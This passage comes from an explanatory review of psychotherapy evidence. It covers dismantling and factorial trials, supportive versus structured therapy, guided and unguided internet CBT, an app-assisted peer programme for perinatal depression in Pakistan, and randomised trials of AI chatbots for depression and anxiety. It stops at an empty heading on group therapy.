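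Removing a component from a therapy made almost no difference. Adding one helped a little, and the gain grew after therapy ended because patients who received the extra component kept improving. Bell and colleagues estimated that at follow-up, about 56% of these patients would do better than the median patient, compared with 44% of the others. Longer treatment doesn't explain the gain, since the advantage at the end of treatment was the same in the 26 studies that kept the amount of therapy equal.

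Researchers' motives might explain why the two designs give different results. They usually add a component because they believe in it, and often remove one because they doubt it. Ten of the dismantling studies removed the eye movements from a trauma treatment in which patients recall the event while following the therapist's moving finger, and many of these studies seemed intended to debunk the eye movements. But the other 20 dismantling studies also found an average difference of almost zero, so the eye movement studies do not account for the result.

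Bell and colleagues reject Ahn and Wampold's inference that null results point to common factors. If chemotherapy plus radiation worked no better than either alone, they point out, nobody would credit the recovery to the doctor's attention. A therapy may likewise contain two techniques that have the same effect, so either one is enough.

### Why small trials miss small effects

The component studies that Bell and colleagues pooled averaged 23 patients per group. A study of that size has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if the true difference is about 0.84 standard deviations, which is roughly the whole effect of therapy compared with no treatment. One component among several can't plausibly add that much.

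Therapy's usual advantage over a placebo is an effect size of 0.48. If one component supplied half of that, 0.24, a study would need more than 250 patients per group to detect it reliably. A study with 23 per group would find a significant difference about one time in eight, and the other seven times researchers would report that the component made no difference.

*Statistical power in clinical trials of interventions*, an analysis of 256 Cochrane reviews on mood, anxiety and psychotic disorders, reports that trials comparing two active treatments had a median chance of only 7% to 13% of detecting the difference that the pooled evidence suggested. For example, one trial included in the review *Comparative effectiveness of non-pharmacological interventions for social anxiety disorder in adults* (2026) compared exposure, challenging negative thoughts, and both together. It had 11 people per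 treatment, enough to detect only differences of about 1.2 standard deviations or more.

A small sample could explain why one study finds no difference, but it is a weaker explanation when many studies are pooled. Across the 30 dismantling studies, the plausible range for the full treatment's advantage at the end of therapy had an upper limit of 0.12. Removing one component from a multi-part therapy seems to make little difference on average, although a few components could still matter a lot for particular disorders.

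There is even less evidence of this kind for programmes that lay helpers deliver. *Towards person-centered care in global mental health* notes that nearly all trials compare a whole programme with an inactive alternative, and few compare programmes with each other or test their components separately.

*Factorial Designs Help to Understand How Psychological Therapy Works* explains that a study like Jacobson's tests each component only as an addition to one particular set of others. For instance, patients who learned to question automatic thoughts always received behavioural activation too. A factorial trial randomises every component separately, so researchers can use all the patients to test each one, comparing those who got it with those who did not, whatever else they received.

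*Active Components in Internet-Based Cognitive-Behavioral Therapy for Social Anxiety Disorder* (2025) reports a trial that did this with 464 adults. The four components were:

- psychoeducation, which explains what social anxiety is and what keeps it going
- cognitive restructuring, which means testing and revising anxious thoughts
- attention training
- exposure

Each component could be present or absent, which made 16 versions of the programme (2 × 2 × 2 × 2), including one with no components. Each version had only about 29 people, but the test of exposure compared about 232 people who had it with about 232 who did not, enough to reliably detect a difference of around 0.26.

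After eight weeks, people whose programme included exposure had milder social anxiety than those whose programme did not, and the same was true of psychoeducation. Cognitive restructuring and attention training made no significant difference, though people given any version with at least one component did better than those given the version with none. Four months later, the people without exposure or psychoeducation had caught up.

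This result partly supports both sides. Exposure is a technique, and it helped in an internet programme. But psychoeducation gives people a convincing explanation of their problem, which Wampold and others count among the common factors. Participants who didn't receive these components later caught up, which suggests that the right components speed recovery more than they change the eventual outcome. Perhaps people who felt better for other reasons started going to parties and speaking in meetings without being told to.

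### Support on its own, in depression

Researchers have often compared structured therapies for depression with non-directive supportive therapy. In supportive therapy, the therapist listens, reflects back what the patient says and helps the patient express feelings, but doesn't set exercises or teach skills. If a woman said she had stopped seeing her sister, the therapist would say that this sounds lonely, but wouldn't help her plan to phone her sister on Thursday.

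Cuijpers, Driessen and colleagues (2012) pooled 31 studies in *The efficacy of non-directive supportive therapy for adult depression*. Supportive therapy was 0.58 standard deviations more effective than control conditions and 0.20 less effective than other therapies. If the standard deviation is 5 points, as in the invented trial described earlier, a gap of 0.20 is one point on a 27-point questionnaire. This gap disappeared when the researchers adjusted for allegiance, a research team's preference for one of the therapies it is testing.

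Researchers' allegiance to a therapy can distort a trial without any dishonesty. A team that has spent years on CBT may train its CBT therapists with great care and give the supportive therapists little more than an instruction not to use CBT. *The efficacy of individual humanistic experiential therapies for the treatment of depression* criticises many trials for using supportive counselling as a poorly defined control for the treatment that interested the researchers. It also cites a larger analysis from 2021 in which counselling did worse than other therapies overall, but not in the trials with a low risk of bias.

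Adjusting for researchers' allegiance to a therapy might also remove a real difference. Bell and colleagues mention the argument that researchers may prefer a therapy because earlier evidence favoured it, although they also cite an analysis that attributes the link between allegiance and results to bias. Other pooled results are consistent with technique having some effect. *Comparative Efficacy of Seven Psychotherapeutic Interventions for Patients with Depression* combined direct and indirect comparisons from 198 studies with 15,118 patients. All seven therapies, including supportive therapy, worked better than a waiting list. Differences between them ranged from 0.01 to 0.30. The largest was the advantage of interpersonal therapy, which works on the patient's current relationships, over supportive therapy, and its plausible range was wide, from 0.05 to 0.54.

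Cuijpers, Driessen and colleagues also estimated how much different factors contribute to depressed patients' improvement in therapy. National Elf Service's summary for clinicians, *Are the specific techniques used by different psychotherapists likely to help people*, gives the shares as 33.3% for influences outside therapy (such as natural recovery), 49.6% for non-specific factors and 17.1% for specific techniques. These shares follow from counting supportive therapy's advantage over control groups (0.58) as the non-specific part, the further advantage of other therapies (0.20) as the specific part, and improvement outside therapy as about 0.39. The total is 1.17, and 0.58 is 49.6% of it.

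This division is based on trials, unlike the popular 1992 pie chart, but it depends on debatable assumptions. It treats supportive therapy as containing no technique, although helping someone put a feeling into words is arguably a technique. If being on a waiting list slows recovery, control groups improve less than they otherwise would, and the estimate of the non-specific share is too high. The specific share could be close to zero if the adjustment for researcher allegiance is right. Cuijpers, Driessen and colleagues concluded that techniques contribute little in mild to moderate depression and perhaps nothing for many patients.

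In the Thinking Healthy trial in Pakistan, regular visits achieved much less when the visitors lacked the special training and manual. These visitors had not learned to treat depression by supportive listening or any other method, so the success of supportive therapy in trials may depend on skills and a setting that ordinary friendly contact lacks.

### Exposure and the disorders that need it

In exposure and response prevention, the form of exposure therapy used for obsessive-compulsive disorder, a man who fears contamination might touch a bin lid and then not wash his hands. His anxiety rises but usually falls if he holds out, and after many repetitions he learns that he can cope and that the disaster he expected does not come. A sympathetic listener who assures him that his hands are clean gives him relief for an hour, but he may need the same assurance next time, much as he needs to wash.

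In a 1993 trial of obsessive-compulsive disorder reviewed by DeRubeis and colleagues, individual and group exposure both worked better than relaxation training. In an earlier trial, where all patients also took either the drug clomipramine or a placebo, exposure again reduced symptoms more than relaxation. The relaxation patients had a therapist, regular sessions and a treatment to believe in, so these trials show more than the benefit of exposure over no treatment. But they don't compare exposure directly with supportive therapy.

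In 1991 Edna Foa and colleagues compared treatments for post-traumatic stress by assigning rape survivors to exposure, stress-inoculation training (which teaches ways of managing anxiety) or supportive counselling. When treatment ended, patients in the exposure and stress-inoculation groups were doing better than those who had counselling. By follow-up, the exposure group had the fewest symptoms. A later trial by Foa's team also found exposure more effective than stress-inoculation training. But such trials can include a weak form of supportive counselling, as in the study of road accident survivors whose therapists avoided encouraging them to drive. Discouraging a patient from facing a fear could well be worse than not mentioning it.

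The clearest recent test involves social anxiety disorder, an intense fear of being judged by others. In *Therapist-Guided Internet-Delivered Cognitive Behavioral Therapy vs Internet-Delivered Supportive Therapy* (2021), Nordh, Wahlund and colleagues randomly assigned 103 Swedes aged 10 to 17 to one of the two online treatments. Both lasted ten weeks and included written support from a therapist, three video calls of 20 to 30 minutes and separate material for parents.

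In the CBT version, the young people gradually faced social situations (exposure), practised social skills, and learned to turn their attention outwards. They also learned to give up safety behaviours, which are habits that hide anxiety, such as rehearsing every sentence before saying it. The supportive version covered social anxiety, healthy habits and friendship. Its therapists encouraged participants to find their own ways to handle difficult situations and to keep using those that helped. It left out exposure and the other main components of CBT.

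Psychologists who did not know which treatment each participant had received rated the severity of the disorder from 0 to 8. Three months after treatment, the average had fallen from 5.06 to 3.96 in the CBT group and from 4.94 to 4.48 in the supportive group. The effect size was 0.67 in favour of CBT, with a plausible range from 0.21 to 1.12. Ratings by the young people (0.64) and their parents (0.83) also favoured CBT. Depressive symptoms improved more with CBT too, with an effect size of 0.47.

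Most participants in both groups still had the disorder. Fifteen of 49 in the CBT group no longer had it, compared with nine of 50 in the supportive group, a difference that could be due to chance. Quality of life did not differ significantly between the groups either. Nordh and colleagues note that about 50% to 60% of young people no longer have the diagnosis after face-to-face CBT, and they regard the online version as a first step, followed by fuller treatment if needed.

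Two differences other than technique might have helped the CBT group. Participants found the supportive treatment somewhat less credible, so they may have expected less from it. Credibility was not related to how much they improved, though, which makes this explanation less likely. Therapists also spent more time on the CBT participants. But the gap between the two groups is more than three times the average deficit of supportive therapy in depression, and a little extra therapist time seems unlikely to account for all of it.

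In *Internet-delivered therapist-assisted cognitive therapy for adolescent social anxiety disorder (OSCA)*, Leigh and Clark (2022) assigned 43 adolescents to an online treatment with therapist help or to a waiting list. After treatment, 77% of the treated group no longer had the diagnosis, compared with 14% of the waiting list group. Changes in anxious thoughts and safety behaviours, which the therapy targets, statistically accounted for the benefit. The trial compared the treatment only with a waiting list and was small for an analysis of mediators, but its result fits with Nordh and colleagues' finding that support without these techniques achieves less.

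### Where warmth is nearly enough

How much a supportive helper can do without specific techniques depends on the person's problem:

| Problem | Is warm support nearly enough? | Main reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Loneliness | Probably, in the short term | The best evidence is one four-week trial of phone calls against no calls |
| Mild to moderate depression | Nearly, when a therapist gives it | Ordinary visits did much worse than a trained method in Pakistan |
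| Severe depression | Unclear | The conclusion about supportive therapy covers milder cases |
| Social anxiety disorder | No | People without exposure caught up within months in the 2025 trial |
| Panic disorder | Probably not | The trials compared two structured treatments, with no group that had support alone |
| Post-traumatic stress disorder | No | Some trials gave patients a weak form of supportive counselling |
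| Obsessive-compulsive disorder | Almost certainly not | The trials compared exposure with relaxation rather than with support |

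## What happens when the human helper's part is reduced or shared with software?

People who work through an online therapy programme for depression on their own improve less than people with a human guide. The difference is small on average and disappears within about six months, but it is larger for people with more severe symptoms. Guides also make people more likely to keep going, although finishing more of a programme doesn't always mean feeling better. Most of this evidence comes from internet CBT, where researchers can keep the exercises the same and vary only the human help. Trials of supportive therapy instead kept the helper and removed the exercises.

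### Guided and unguided programmes

A typical internet programme for depression has about eight online sessions over nine weeks. Each session explains an idea, such as how avoiding friends can deepen low mood, and sets exercises. In a guided programme, a therapist or a trained lay person also comments on the user's work, live or in writing. An unguided programme offers at most automatic messages and technical help.

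*Internet-based Cognitive Behavioral Therapy for Depression* (Karyotaki, Efthimiou and colleagues, 2021) analysed the original data on 8,107 people from 36 trials. The table shows how much lower users' depression scores were than those of two comparison groups at the end of treatment, on a questionnaire scored from 0 to 27.

| Comparison group | Guided programme | Unguided programme |
|---|---|---|
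| Usual care | 1.7 points lower | 0.9 points lower |
| Waiting list | 3.3 points lower | 2.5 points lower |

Guidance added 0.8 points, with a plausible range from 0.2 to 1.4. A single patient would hardly notice this difference, since the smallest change that matters on this questionnaire is about three points. But it nearly doubled the programmes' small advantage over usual care. Symptoms fell by at least half in 48% of people with a guide and 37% of people without one. Only five of the trials compared the two formats directly, so the estimate also depends on comparisons between trials.

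Unguided programmes may help less than they appear to. *Exploring the Role of Persuasive Design in Unguided Internet-Delivered Cognitive Behavioral Therapy* pooled 34 trials for depression and found an average effect of 0.31 standard deviations against control groups. The effect fell to 0.22 after the researchers left out the weakest studies and adjusted for negative results that probably went unpublished.

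The value of a guide depended most on how depressed people were at the start. Among people with mild symptoms (scores of 5 to 9), guided and unguided users ended up about the same. Karyotaki and colleagues caution that these estimates are imprecise, so guidance could still help some of them. Among those with moderate depression, 46% of guided users and 39% of unguided users responded to treatment. With moderately severe depression, the figures were 55% and 40%.

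Guided users no longer did better than unguided ones at six months (eight trials) or twelve months (eight trials). By twelve months, the guided programmes' lead over usual care had also shrunk to half a point, which could be due to chance.

A Swedish trial of an online programme for social anxiety shows that such a gap can close. The programme used psychodynamic therapy, which looks for the hidden emotional conflicts behind symptoms. Researchers assigned 181 adults to the programme with a guide, the programme alone or a waiting list. The guides were five psychology students in their final term. After eight weeks, 48% of the guided group had improved substantially, compared with 31% of the unguided group and 8% of the waiting list. Over the next year, the guided group's scores barely changed, while the unguided group improved by another nine points on a 144-point scale and caught up. The waiting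 list group had started treatment by then, so it is unclear how much of the catching up was natural recovery.

### Why a guide keeps people going

Guidance has a larger effect on how much of a programme people complete than on how they feel afterwards. In the trials that Karyotaki and colleagues analysed, guided users completed 76% of sessions on average and unguided users 54%. The share who left the study differed less, at 25% and 29%, because people can stop using a programme and still fill in the questionnaires.

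In 2011 the psychologists David Mohr, Pim Cuijpers and Kenneth Lehman proposed that people persist because they expect to answer for their actions to someone they see as trustworthy, well-meaning and competent. They called this supportive accountability. A man who has told his coach that he will ring his brother by Thursday may do it partly because the coach will ask on Friday. If the coach scolds him or sets goals without his agreement, the pressure will put him off. Someone who is already highly motivated should need a coach less.

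If this is right, a guide's attention should matter more than their clinical skill, and plain encouragement should reduce dropout. *Dismantling, optimising, and personalising internet cognitive behavioural therapy for depression* (2021), an analysis of 76 trials, found that combining human and automated encouragement cut the odds of dropping out by about two thirds. If 30 of every 100 people would otherwise have dropped out, about 12 would with the encouragement. The true effect could be much smaller, however, because the plausible range for the reduction in odds is 7% to 87%.

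The same analysis suggests that the choice of exercises matters at least as much as having a guide. Adding behavioural activation lowered depression scores by an estimated 1.8 points, and adding relaxation raised them by 1.2. Papola and colleagues found the same pattern in the manuals lay helpers use.

The evidence on guides' qualifications is mixed. Karyotaki and colleagues compared trials in which the guides were lay people, psychology students or licensed therapists and found no strong evidence that the results differed. But only six trials used lay guides and five used licensed therapists, so the comparison could have missed a moderate difference.

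A newer pooled analysis of 141 trials sorted programmes into seven levels of support. Individual clinical guidance, mostly from licensed therapists, had the largest effect against usual care, at 0.42 standard deviations. The effect was 0.31 for brief, fairly standard feedback from a coach, 0.30 for automated messages and 0.15 for technical help alone. Clinical guidance was clearly better than encouragement alone, by 0.19, so a guide probably does more than hold people to their plans. Most of the other differences could be due to chance. The similar figures for coaches and automated messages are encouraging for developers of AI support, but only 12 of the programmes relied on automated messages.

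Contact with a person before the programme begins may provide some of the benefit of a guide. In the 104 of 141 trials where participants first had some human contact, such as a diagnostic interview or a doctor's referral, the level of support after that made no significant difference. In the 38 trials without such contact, clinical guidance was better than the other formats by 0.32 to 0.68. *The effectiveness of self guided interventions in adults* found that self-guided programmes for depression had larger effects in trials that began with a human screening. A user who has spoken to someone may feel that somebody is following her progress. But researchers did not assign the first contact at random, and people who are willing to do an interview may be more committed from the start.

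People can also persist with a programme without recovering. *Self-directed Technology-Based Therapeutic Methods for Adult Patients Receiving Mental Health Services* describes a trial of online programmes for generalised anxiety in which phone or email guidance raised completion rates. Six and twelve months later, anxiety was no better in any of the groups. Some people persist without a guide. *Safety and Efficacy of Modular Digital Psychotherapy for Social Anxiety* (2025) reports two trials of Alena, a smartphone app that delivers CBT for social anxiety with no therapist. The typical user completed 91% of the programme in the first trial and 85% in the second. Symptoms fell by 0.47 and 0.42 standard deviations more than on a waiting list. Social anxiety may be a special case, since people who fear being judged might find it easier to practise when nobody is watching.

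### Help that people can ask for

Support on demand falls between guided and unguided help. Users work alone but can write to a clinician whenever they like. This arrangement should be less effective than scheduled feedback if accountability depends on someone checking, but about as effective if people mainly need to know that help is available.

Swedish researchers compared scheduled support with support on demand in 99 adults with social anxiety disorder. Everyone received the same nine modules of CBT, including exposure. Half had a personal clinician who commented on their exercises on a fixed day each week. The other half could send a message when they wanted to, but hardly anyone did. They sent fewer than one message on average during the whole treatment, compared with 15 in the scheduled group. Clinicians spent about 14 minutes a week on each person in the scheduled group and well under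 a minute on each person in the on-demand group.

The scheduled group completed 79% of the modules and the on-demand group 64%, but social anxiety fell by 21 points in the scheduled group and 22 in the on-demand group on the 144-point scale. The trial was too small to show that the formats are equivalent, because the true difference could plausibly be as large as about 0.4 standard deviations in either direction. The on-demand group also started out 11 points more anxious, so it had more room to improve. People who completed more modules improved more in the on-demand group, but this link did not appear in the scheduled group, perhaps because motivated people do well on their own and weekly feedback helps less motivated people keep up.

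Heather Hadjistavropoulos and colleagues also found similar results for the two formats in routine care for anxiety and depression. In a small trial for generalised anxiety, on-demand support worked as well as scheduled support, but participants preferred scheduled support. The evidence so far suggests that, for many people, a clinician who is available on request can replace weekly feedback at a small fraction of the cost. In all of these trials, though, participants could write to a real person.

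### An app and a lay mother as co-therapists

The Thinking Healthy programme in Pakistan kept the human helper in the room and used software for the part of the work that requires training. Health workers had many other duties, and results tended to weaken outside the research setting. The team had also tried local mothers as helpers, but the benefit shrank in the longer term. They suspected that helpers with little training followed the manual less closely over time.

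*Technology-assisted peer therapy* (Atif, Nazir and colleagues, 2022) describes an app that the team designed with women who had been depressed, their husbands and health workers. Animated characters playing a therapist, depressed mothers and their relatives act out stories about everyday problems. Each segment lasts up to three minutes and makes one or two points. The app then pauses so the helper can ask the woman how the story compares with her own life and encourage her to plan something. The app uses speech instead of text because about half of the women could not read, and it works offline.

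The helper, whom the researchers call a peer, is a local woman with experience of motherhood and no background in health care. The early prototype had only play, pause and rewind buttons, and peers could operate it after a two-hour demonstration. Atif and colleagues call the app and the peer "co-therapists". The people who helped design the app insisted that sessions not rely too heavily on the animated therapist.

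In *Technology-assisted cognitive-behavioral therapy for perinatal depression delivered by lived-experience peers*, Rahman, Malik and colleagues (2025) compared this arrangement with the established programme. They randomly assigned 70 villages near Rawalpindi to one or the other and enrolled 980 pregnant women found to have major depression in a diagnostic interview. Both versions had eight sessions in the woman's home, ending three months after the birth.

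| | App and peer | Community health worker |
|---|---|---|
| Helpers | 50 local women with 10 to 16 years of schooling | 40 Lady Health Workers, who have 15 months of general health training |
| Training for the programme | 18 hours over three days, from an experienced peer | Five days, from specialists |
| Supervision | Experienced peers, who had online supervision from a specialist | Specialists, for half a day each month |
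| Source of the CBT content | Animated characters on a tablet | The health worker, using a manual |
| In remission three months after the birth | 92.3% | 83.5% |
| In remission six months after the birth | 92.0% | 89.7% |
| Average depression score at three months (0 to 27) | 3.25 | 4.33 |
| Average depression score at six months | 3.18 | 3.41 |

Rahman and colleagues aimed only to show that the new version was no more than 10 percentage points worse. At three months it was 8.9 points better (plausible range 4.3 to 13.6). The gap was wider among women who started with more severe symptoms (92% against 79%), though the trial was too small to test such subgroups properly. Anxiety and disability did not differ between the groups.

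By six months, the difference in remission could have been chance, because the health workers' patients had caught up while the peers' patients had not relapsed. Rahman and colleagues argue that faster recovery is still valuable, because the first months after a birth matter for the child's care and the bond between mother and baby.

The remission rates cover only the women researchers could interview, which left out 134 of the 980 at three months. Filling in the missing results statistically made almost no difference. The interviewers did not know which version each woman had received, but the women did. An animated programme on a tablet may have raised their hopes more than a familiar health worker did.

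Like SUMMIT, the trial had no untreated group, so it can't show how much either version improved recovery. Between a quarter and a third of people with depression recover within three to six months without treatment. The trial's rates of 92% and 84% are above the 77% in the original Thinking Healthy trial, which could mean the programme has improved or these women were more likely to recover anyway.

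The new version cost slightly more in the trial, at $69 per woman against $59, mainly because of the tablets. If each helper saw as many women as she could in a year, Rahman and colleagues estimate that the cost would fall to $24 with the app and $44 without it. These figures leave out the $148,000 spent designing the app.

The result also doesn't show that the app caused the better outcome, because the trial compared peers who used the app with health workers who didn't. Rahman and colleagues acknowledge that peers may have had more time and enthusiasm than health workers with hundreds of households to look after. To separate these explanations, a trial would also need peers without the app and health workers with it. Testing whether software could replace the helper would require another group that used the app alone.

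### What a comparison of two treatments can reveal about how they work

Waqas, Seward and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing standard and technology-assisted peer-delivered CBT for perinatal depression*, used data on 823 of the women to look for the reason behind any difference in results. They tested six possible mediators, five of which they measured by questionnaire three months after the birth:

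- the number of sessions attended
- how active the woman was in looking after her own wellbeing
- how much support she felt she had from family, friends and a partner
- her confidence in solving problems
- how often she questioned unhelpful thoughts
- how empathetic she found her helper

Six months after the birth, the average depression score was 0.214 points lower in the app group than in the health workers' group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Perceived social support was the only mediator with a detectable effect, and it accounted for 0.072 points. Waqas and colleagues describe this as 33% of the total, but that percentage is not very informative because the total difference may not be real. The 0.072 points are also only about a fortieth of the smallest change that matters to patients.

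The helper's empathy and the women's CBT skills did not explain the difference between the groups, but they may still have helped women in both. In the simplest mediation analysis, the effect through a mediator is the difference in the mediator between the two groups, multiplied by the mediator's effect on the outcome. Suppose that untreated women score 10 on a test of problem-solving and that women in both treatment groups reach 18. If each extra point lowers depression by 0.25 points, better problem-solving has lowered depression by two points in each group. But the two groups have the same problem-solving score, so the estimated effect through problem-solving would be zero.

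Waqas and colleagues similarly suggest that the animated stories taught CBT so consistently that the two groups ended up with similar skills. They also think their questionnaires may have missed how deeply women absorbed the ideas. Earlier studies compared peer-delivered versions of Thinking Healthy with usual care, so the groups could differ more in what they had learned. In those studies, women's activity as well as their social support helped explain the benefit.

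Within the app group, women who recovered had reported more empathy from their helper, more social support and more use of CBT skills than those who did not. As with alliance, though, recovery could have led to the higher ratings rather than the other way round.

Waqas and colleagues propose a division of labour in which the app delivers the CBT and the peer supplies empathy and brings in the family. This describes the design reasonably well and fits the social support result. But the trial never varied the two parts separately, so it cannot show that the women needed both. It found that a lay mother with three days of training and a well-made app can do at least as well as a trained health worker. This supports sharing the work between a person and software, but it provides no evidence about software alone.

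### Automated empathy in a self-guided programme

Sekizawa and colleagues (2026), in *Effect of AI-Based Natural Language Feedback on Engagement and Clinical Outcomes*, tested software designed to provide some of what a human helper would. They recruited 1,187 Japanese adults aged 20 to 60 through an online research panel and randomly assigned them to three groups. Two groups used the same six-week self-guided CBT programme, and the third was on a waiting list. Each week, users watched a 15-minute video and then wrote down an upsetting situation, the thoughts it set off and a more balanced way to see it.

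In one version of the programme, an animated character responded to what the user had written with sympathetic messages and a matching facial expression. It also gave advice, for example when someone had entered a feeling in the space for a thought. In the other version, the character kept a neutral face and said things like "Uh-huh". The researchers told both groups that they would use "the latest technology" without saying which version they had. This was a careful design because both groups had similar reasons to expect help and the programmes differed only in the feedback.

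The table shows average depression scores on the 27-point scale.

| Group | Start | End of treatment | Three months later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programme with AI feedback (396 people) | 8.79 | 7.90 | 7.37 |
| Programme with neutral responses (397) | 8.73 | 7.75 | 7.17 |
| Waiting list (394) | 8.81 | 8.28 | 7.86 |

Symptoms improved no more in the group that received AI feedback than in the group that received neutral responses, and neither group did significantly better than the waiting list. In an earlier trial with 60 people per group, the same programme without AI had an advantage of 0.65 standard deviations over a waiting list, compared with about 0.13 in this trial.

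The feedback did help people continue. Only about half of the users in each group did the exercise in the first week. By the sixth week, participation had fallen to about 30% with neutral responses and a little over 40% with AI feedback. Almost 48% of the AI group attended at least three of the six sessions, compared with 40% of the neutral-response group. Satisfaction was about the same in both.

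So and colleagues credit the sympathetic messages. People who received one in the first week had about ten times the odds of doing the exercise in every later week, while advice had no clear effect. But the character could respond only to people who had written something. Much of this difference may therefore be between people who started the programme and people who never did. The randomised comparison of the two versions is better evidence, and it shows a much smaller gain.

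The researchers also looked at people who had at least mild symptoms and had attended three or more sessions. At the end of treatment, only the group with neutral responses did better than the waiting list. Three months later, only the AI group did, on one measure (the share of people who scored 10 or more). The researchers suggest that empathy may work slowly and last longer. Chance is a more likely explanation, because they made many comparisons without adjusting for the number. They also compared people who had kept attending with everyone on the waiting list who had symptoms, whether or not they would have kept attending.

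The software was much simpler than a current chatbot. It relied on 28,718 records of earlier users' exercises, and the project appears to date from 2015, based on its ethics approval number, 20150807. The result is therefore poor evidence of what a modern language model could do in the same role.

The participants' mild symptoms also limit what the trial can show. Their average starting score was 8.7, and only 36% scored 10 or more. In Karyotaki and colleagues' data, human guides added little or nothing at that level either. A fairer test would recruit people with moderate or severe depression, who are more likely to benefit from guidance, and include a group with a human guide for comparison.

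## How much do AI chatbots reduce symptoms, and compared with what?

Generative chatbots, which write their replies with a large language model, can converse far more naturally than the animated character in the Japanese trial. On average they lower depressive symptoms a little, but their effect on anxiety is uncertain. They do well against a waiting list but have not done better than the same exercises on paper or a general chatbot with no therapy built in. One large trial found that a chatbot reduced anxiety more than group therapy, but group therapy reduced it no more than a waiting list did. Only one trial, a small one, seems to have randomly assigned people to a chatbot or to supervised lay helpers, and neither clearly beat no treatment.

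The comparison group determines which part of a chatbot's help a trial can test.

| Comparison group | What only the chatbot group receives |
|---|---|
| Waiting list or no treatment | Attention, hope, exercises and conversation, all at once |
| The same exercises on paper | Conversation, and exercises adapted to the person |
| A general chatbot | A therapeutic method built into the software |
| Group therapy | Private help at any hour, but no human company |
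| Supervised lay helpers | A machine's replies in place of a person's |

### Against a waiting list

The best-known trial tested Therabot, a generative chatbot that Michael Heinz and colleagues developed at Dartmouth College. According to CTBH, a Dartmouth research centre, the researchers used advertisements on Meta's platforms to recruit 210 adults with major depression, generalised anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder. They randomly assigned participants to Therabot or a waiting list. Therabot users received a daily prompt to chat for four weeks. For the next four weeks, they could still use the chatbot but received no prompts.

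Depressed Therabot users' scores on the 27-point questionnaire fell by 6.1 points in the first four weeks, compared with 2.6 points on the waiting list. After eight weeks the falls were 7.9 and 4.2 points. Anxiety and eating disorder symptoms also improved significantly more with Therabot. The advantage of about 3.5 points in depression is larger than the three points patients need to notice a change, and close to the advantage of guided internet programmes over waiting lists in Karyotaki and colleagues' data. But depressed people on the waiting list still improved more than 40% as much as those using Therabot.

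Therabot users sent 260 messages on average and spent just over six hours with the chatbot in four weeks. The lay counsellors' patients in India had three to five hours of sessions in total. Therabot's staff stepped in 15 times over safety concerns, such as expressions of suicidal thoughts, and 13 times to correct inappropriate replies from the chatbot, such as medical advice. If half of the participants had access to the chatbot, that is about one intervention for every four users.

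Xi's (2026) summary for clinicians, *Artificial intelligence (AI) chatbot reduced depression, anxiety, and eating disorder risk symptoms*, gives the trial the top rating for evidence. Because participants were randomly assigned, the trial is good evidence that something about having Therabot helped, but it can't show whether the conversation, the CBT exercises, the daily prompts or the pleasure of getting the new treatment made the difference. CTBH notes that later trials need an active control group and a comparison with the same amount of in-person therapy.

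*Real-World Testing of an Artificial Intelligence Conversational Agent* describes a smaller British trial in which researchers offered Wysa, a commercial mental health chatbot, to patients who had been referred to a public talking therapy service in London and were waiting for treatment. Depression scores changed by an average of 2.62 points with Wysa and 2.59 points in the control group. The researchers lost touch with 30 of the 76 participants, so the trial could have missed even a fairly large benefit. Only 99 of the 625 patients they invited had agreed to take part. Patients liked having something to turn to, but the chatbot's limitations put some of them off using it.

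### Against the same exercises on paper

To separate the effect of a CBT chatbot's conversation from that of its exercises, the company Limbic compared its app, Limbic Care, with a PDF workbook that contained the same CBT material. The researchers recruited 540 American adults with symptoms of anxiety or depression from an online research panel, excluding people who reported a risk of self-harm. None of the participants was in therapy. They each picked a course on sleep, worry or low mood, and the researchers encouraged them to work on it four times a week for six weeks.

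Users of the app could talk freely and get sympathetic replies, do the exercises through conversation, or have a guided session in which the software explored a problem and suggested exercises for it. If common factors produce most of therapy's benefit, and a chatbot can supply them, the app should have done clearly better than a static document.

People with the app opened their materials 2.4 times as often as people with the workbook and spent 3.8 times as long on them, but anxiety and depression improved by about the same amount in both groups. The trial had 322 people in the app group and 206 in the workbook group, after the researchers excluded 12 workbook users who had used the app on their own. A trial this size can reliably detect a difference of about a quarter of a standard deviation, or little more than one point on the 27-point scale. The conversation may have added a small benefit,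 but a large one is unlikely.

As in the Japanese trial, more engagement did not relieve symptoms more. Both groups in the Limbic trial improved over the six weeks, but there was no untreated group to compare them with.

Limbic's researchers also found that people who used the app's personalised features had larger reductions in anxiety and better wellbeing than people with the workbook. Those people chose to use the features, so they may have been more determined to get better. A fair test would randomly assign some app users to a version without the personalisation.

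### Against a general chatbot

Kuta, Novak and colleagues, in *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot* (2026), tested what a built-in therapeutic method adds to a chatbot. The 147 participants were adults not receiving psychiatric treatment. One group used ChatMind, an app that leads people through solution-focused therapy, a brief method in which the client says what they want to change and finds a small step towards it. A second group talked to ChatGPT about whatever was bothering them for at least ten minutes, three times a week. A third group had no intervention during the three-week trial and got ChatMind afterwards.

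On the 27-point depression questionnaire, ChatMind users did better than the untreated group by 0.47 standard deviations and ChatGPT users by 0.44. The two chatbots differed by a fifth of a point. On a second depression questionnaire, their leads over the untreated group were only 0.25 and 0.12. Chance could explain those leads, as well as the differences in anxiety and wellbeing.

ChatGPT may have matched the therapy app because both groups received similar techniques, as patients of both kinds of helper in SUMMIT did. ChatGPT's training text included a great deal about therapy, and Kuta and colleagues told participants to treat it as an AI therapy chatbot, so it may well have suggested goals and small steps without being asked. A supporter of common factors could instead say that the two matched because both offered attention and hope.

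The groups were also small, with 44 people using ChatMind and 60 using ChatGPT, so the trial could reliably detect only differences of about half a standard deviation or more. Only 39% of the ChatMind group completed all nine sessions, compared with 62% of the ChatGPT group, which may have reduced ChatMind's advantage. The researchers recruited some participants through another app from ChatMind's parent company, and everyone knew which group they were in.

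Trials with students show a similar contrast between weak and strong comparisons. *Efficacy of artificial intelligence-driven conversational agents (chatbots) for mental health promotion*, a review from October 2026, pooled a few comparisons with inactive or low-intensity control groups. Chatbots outperformed these controls by 0.41 standard deviations for depression and 0.44 for anxiety. The review also pooled two comparisons of a chatbot called MYLO with other conversational software and found no reliable difference in either depression or anxiety. Two comparisons are too few to show that MYLO and the other software were equally effective.

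### Against group therapy

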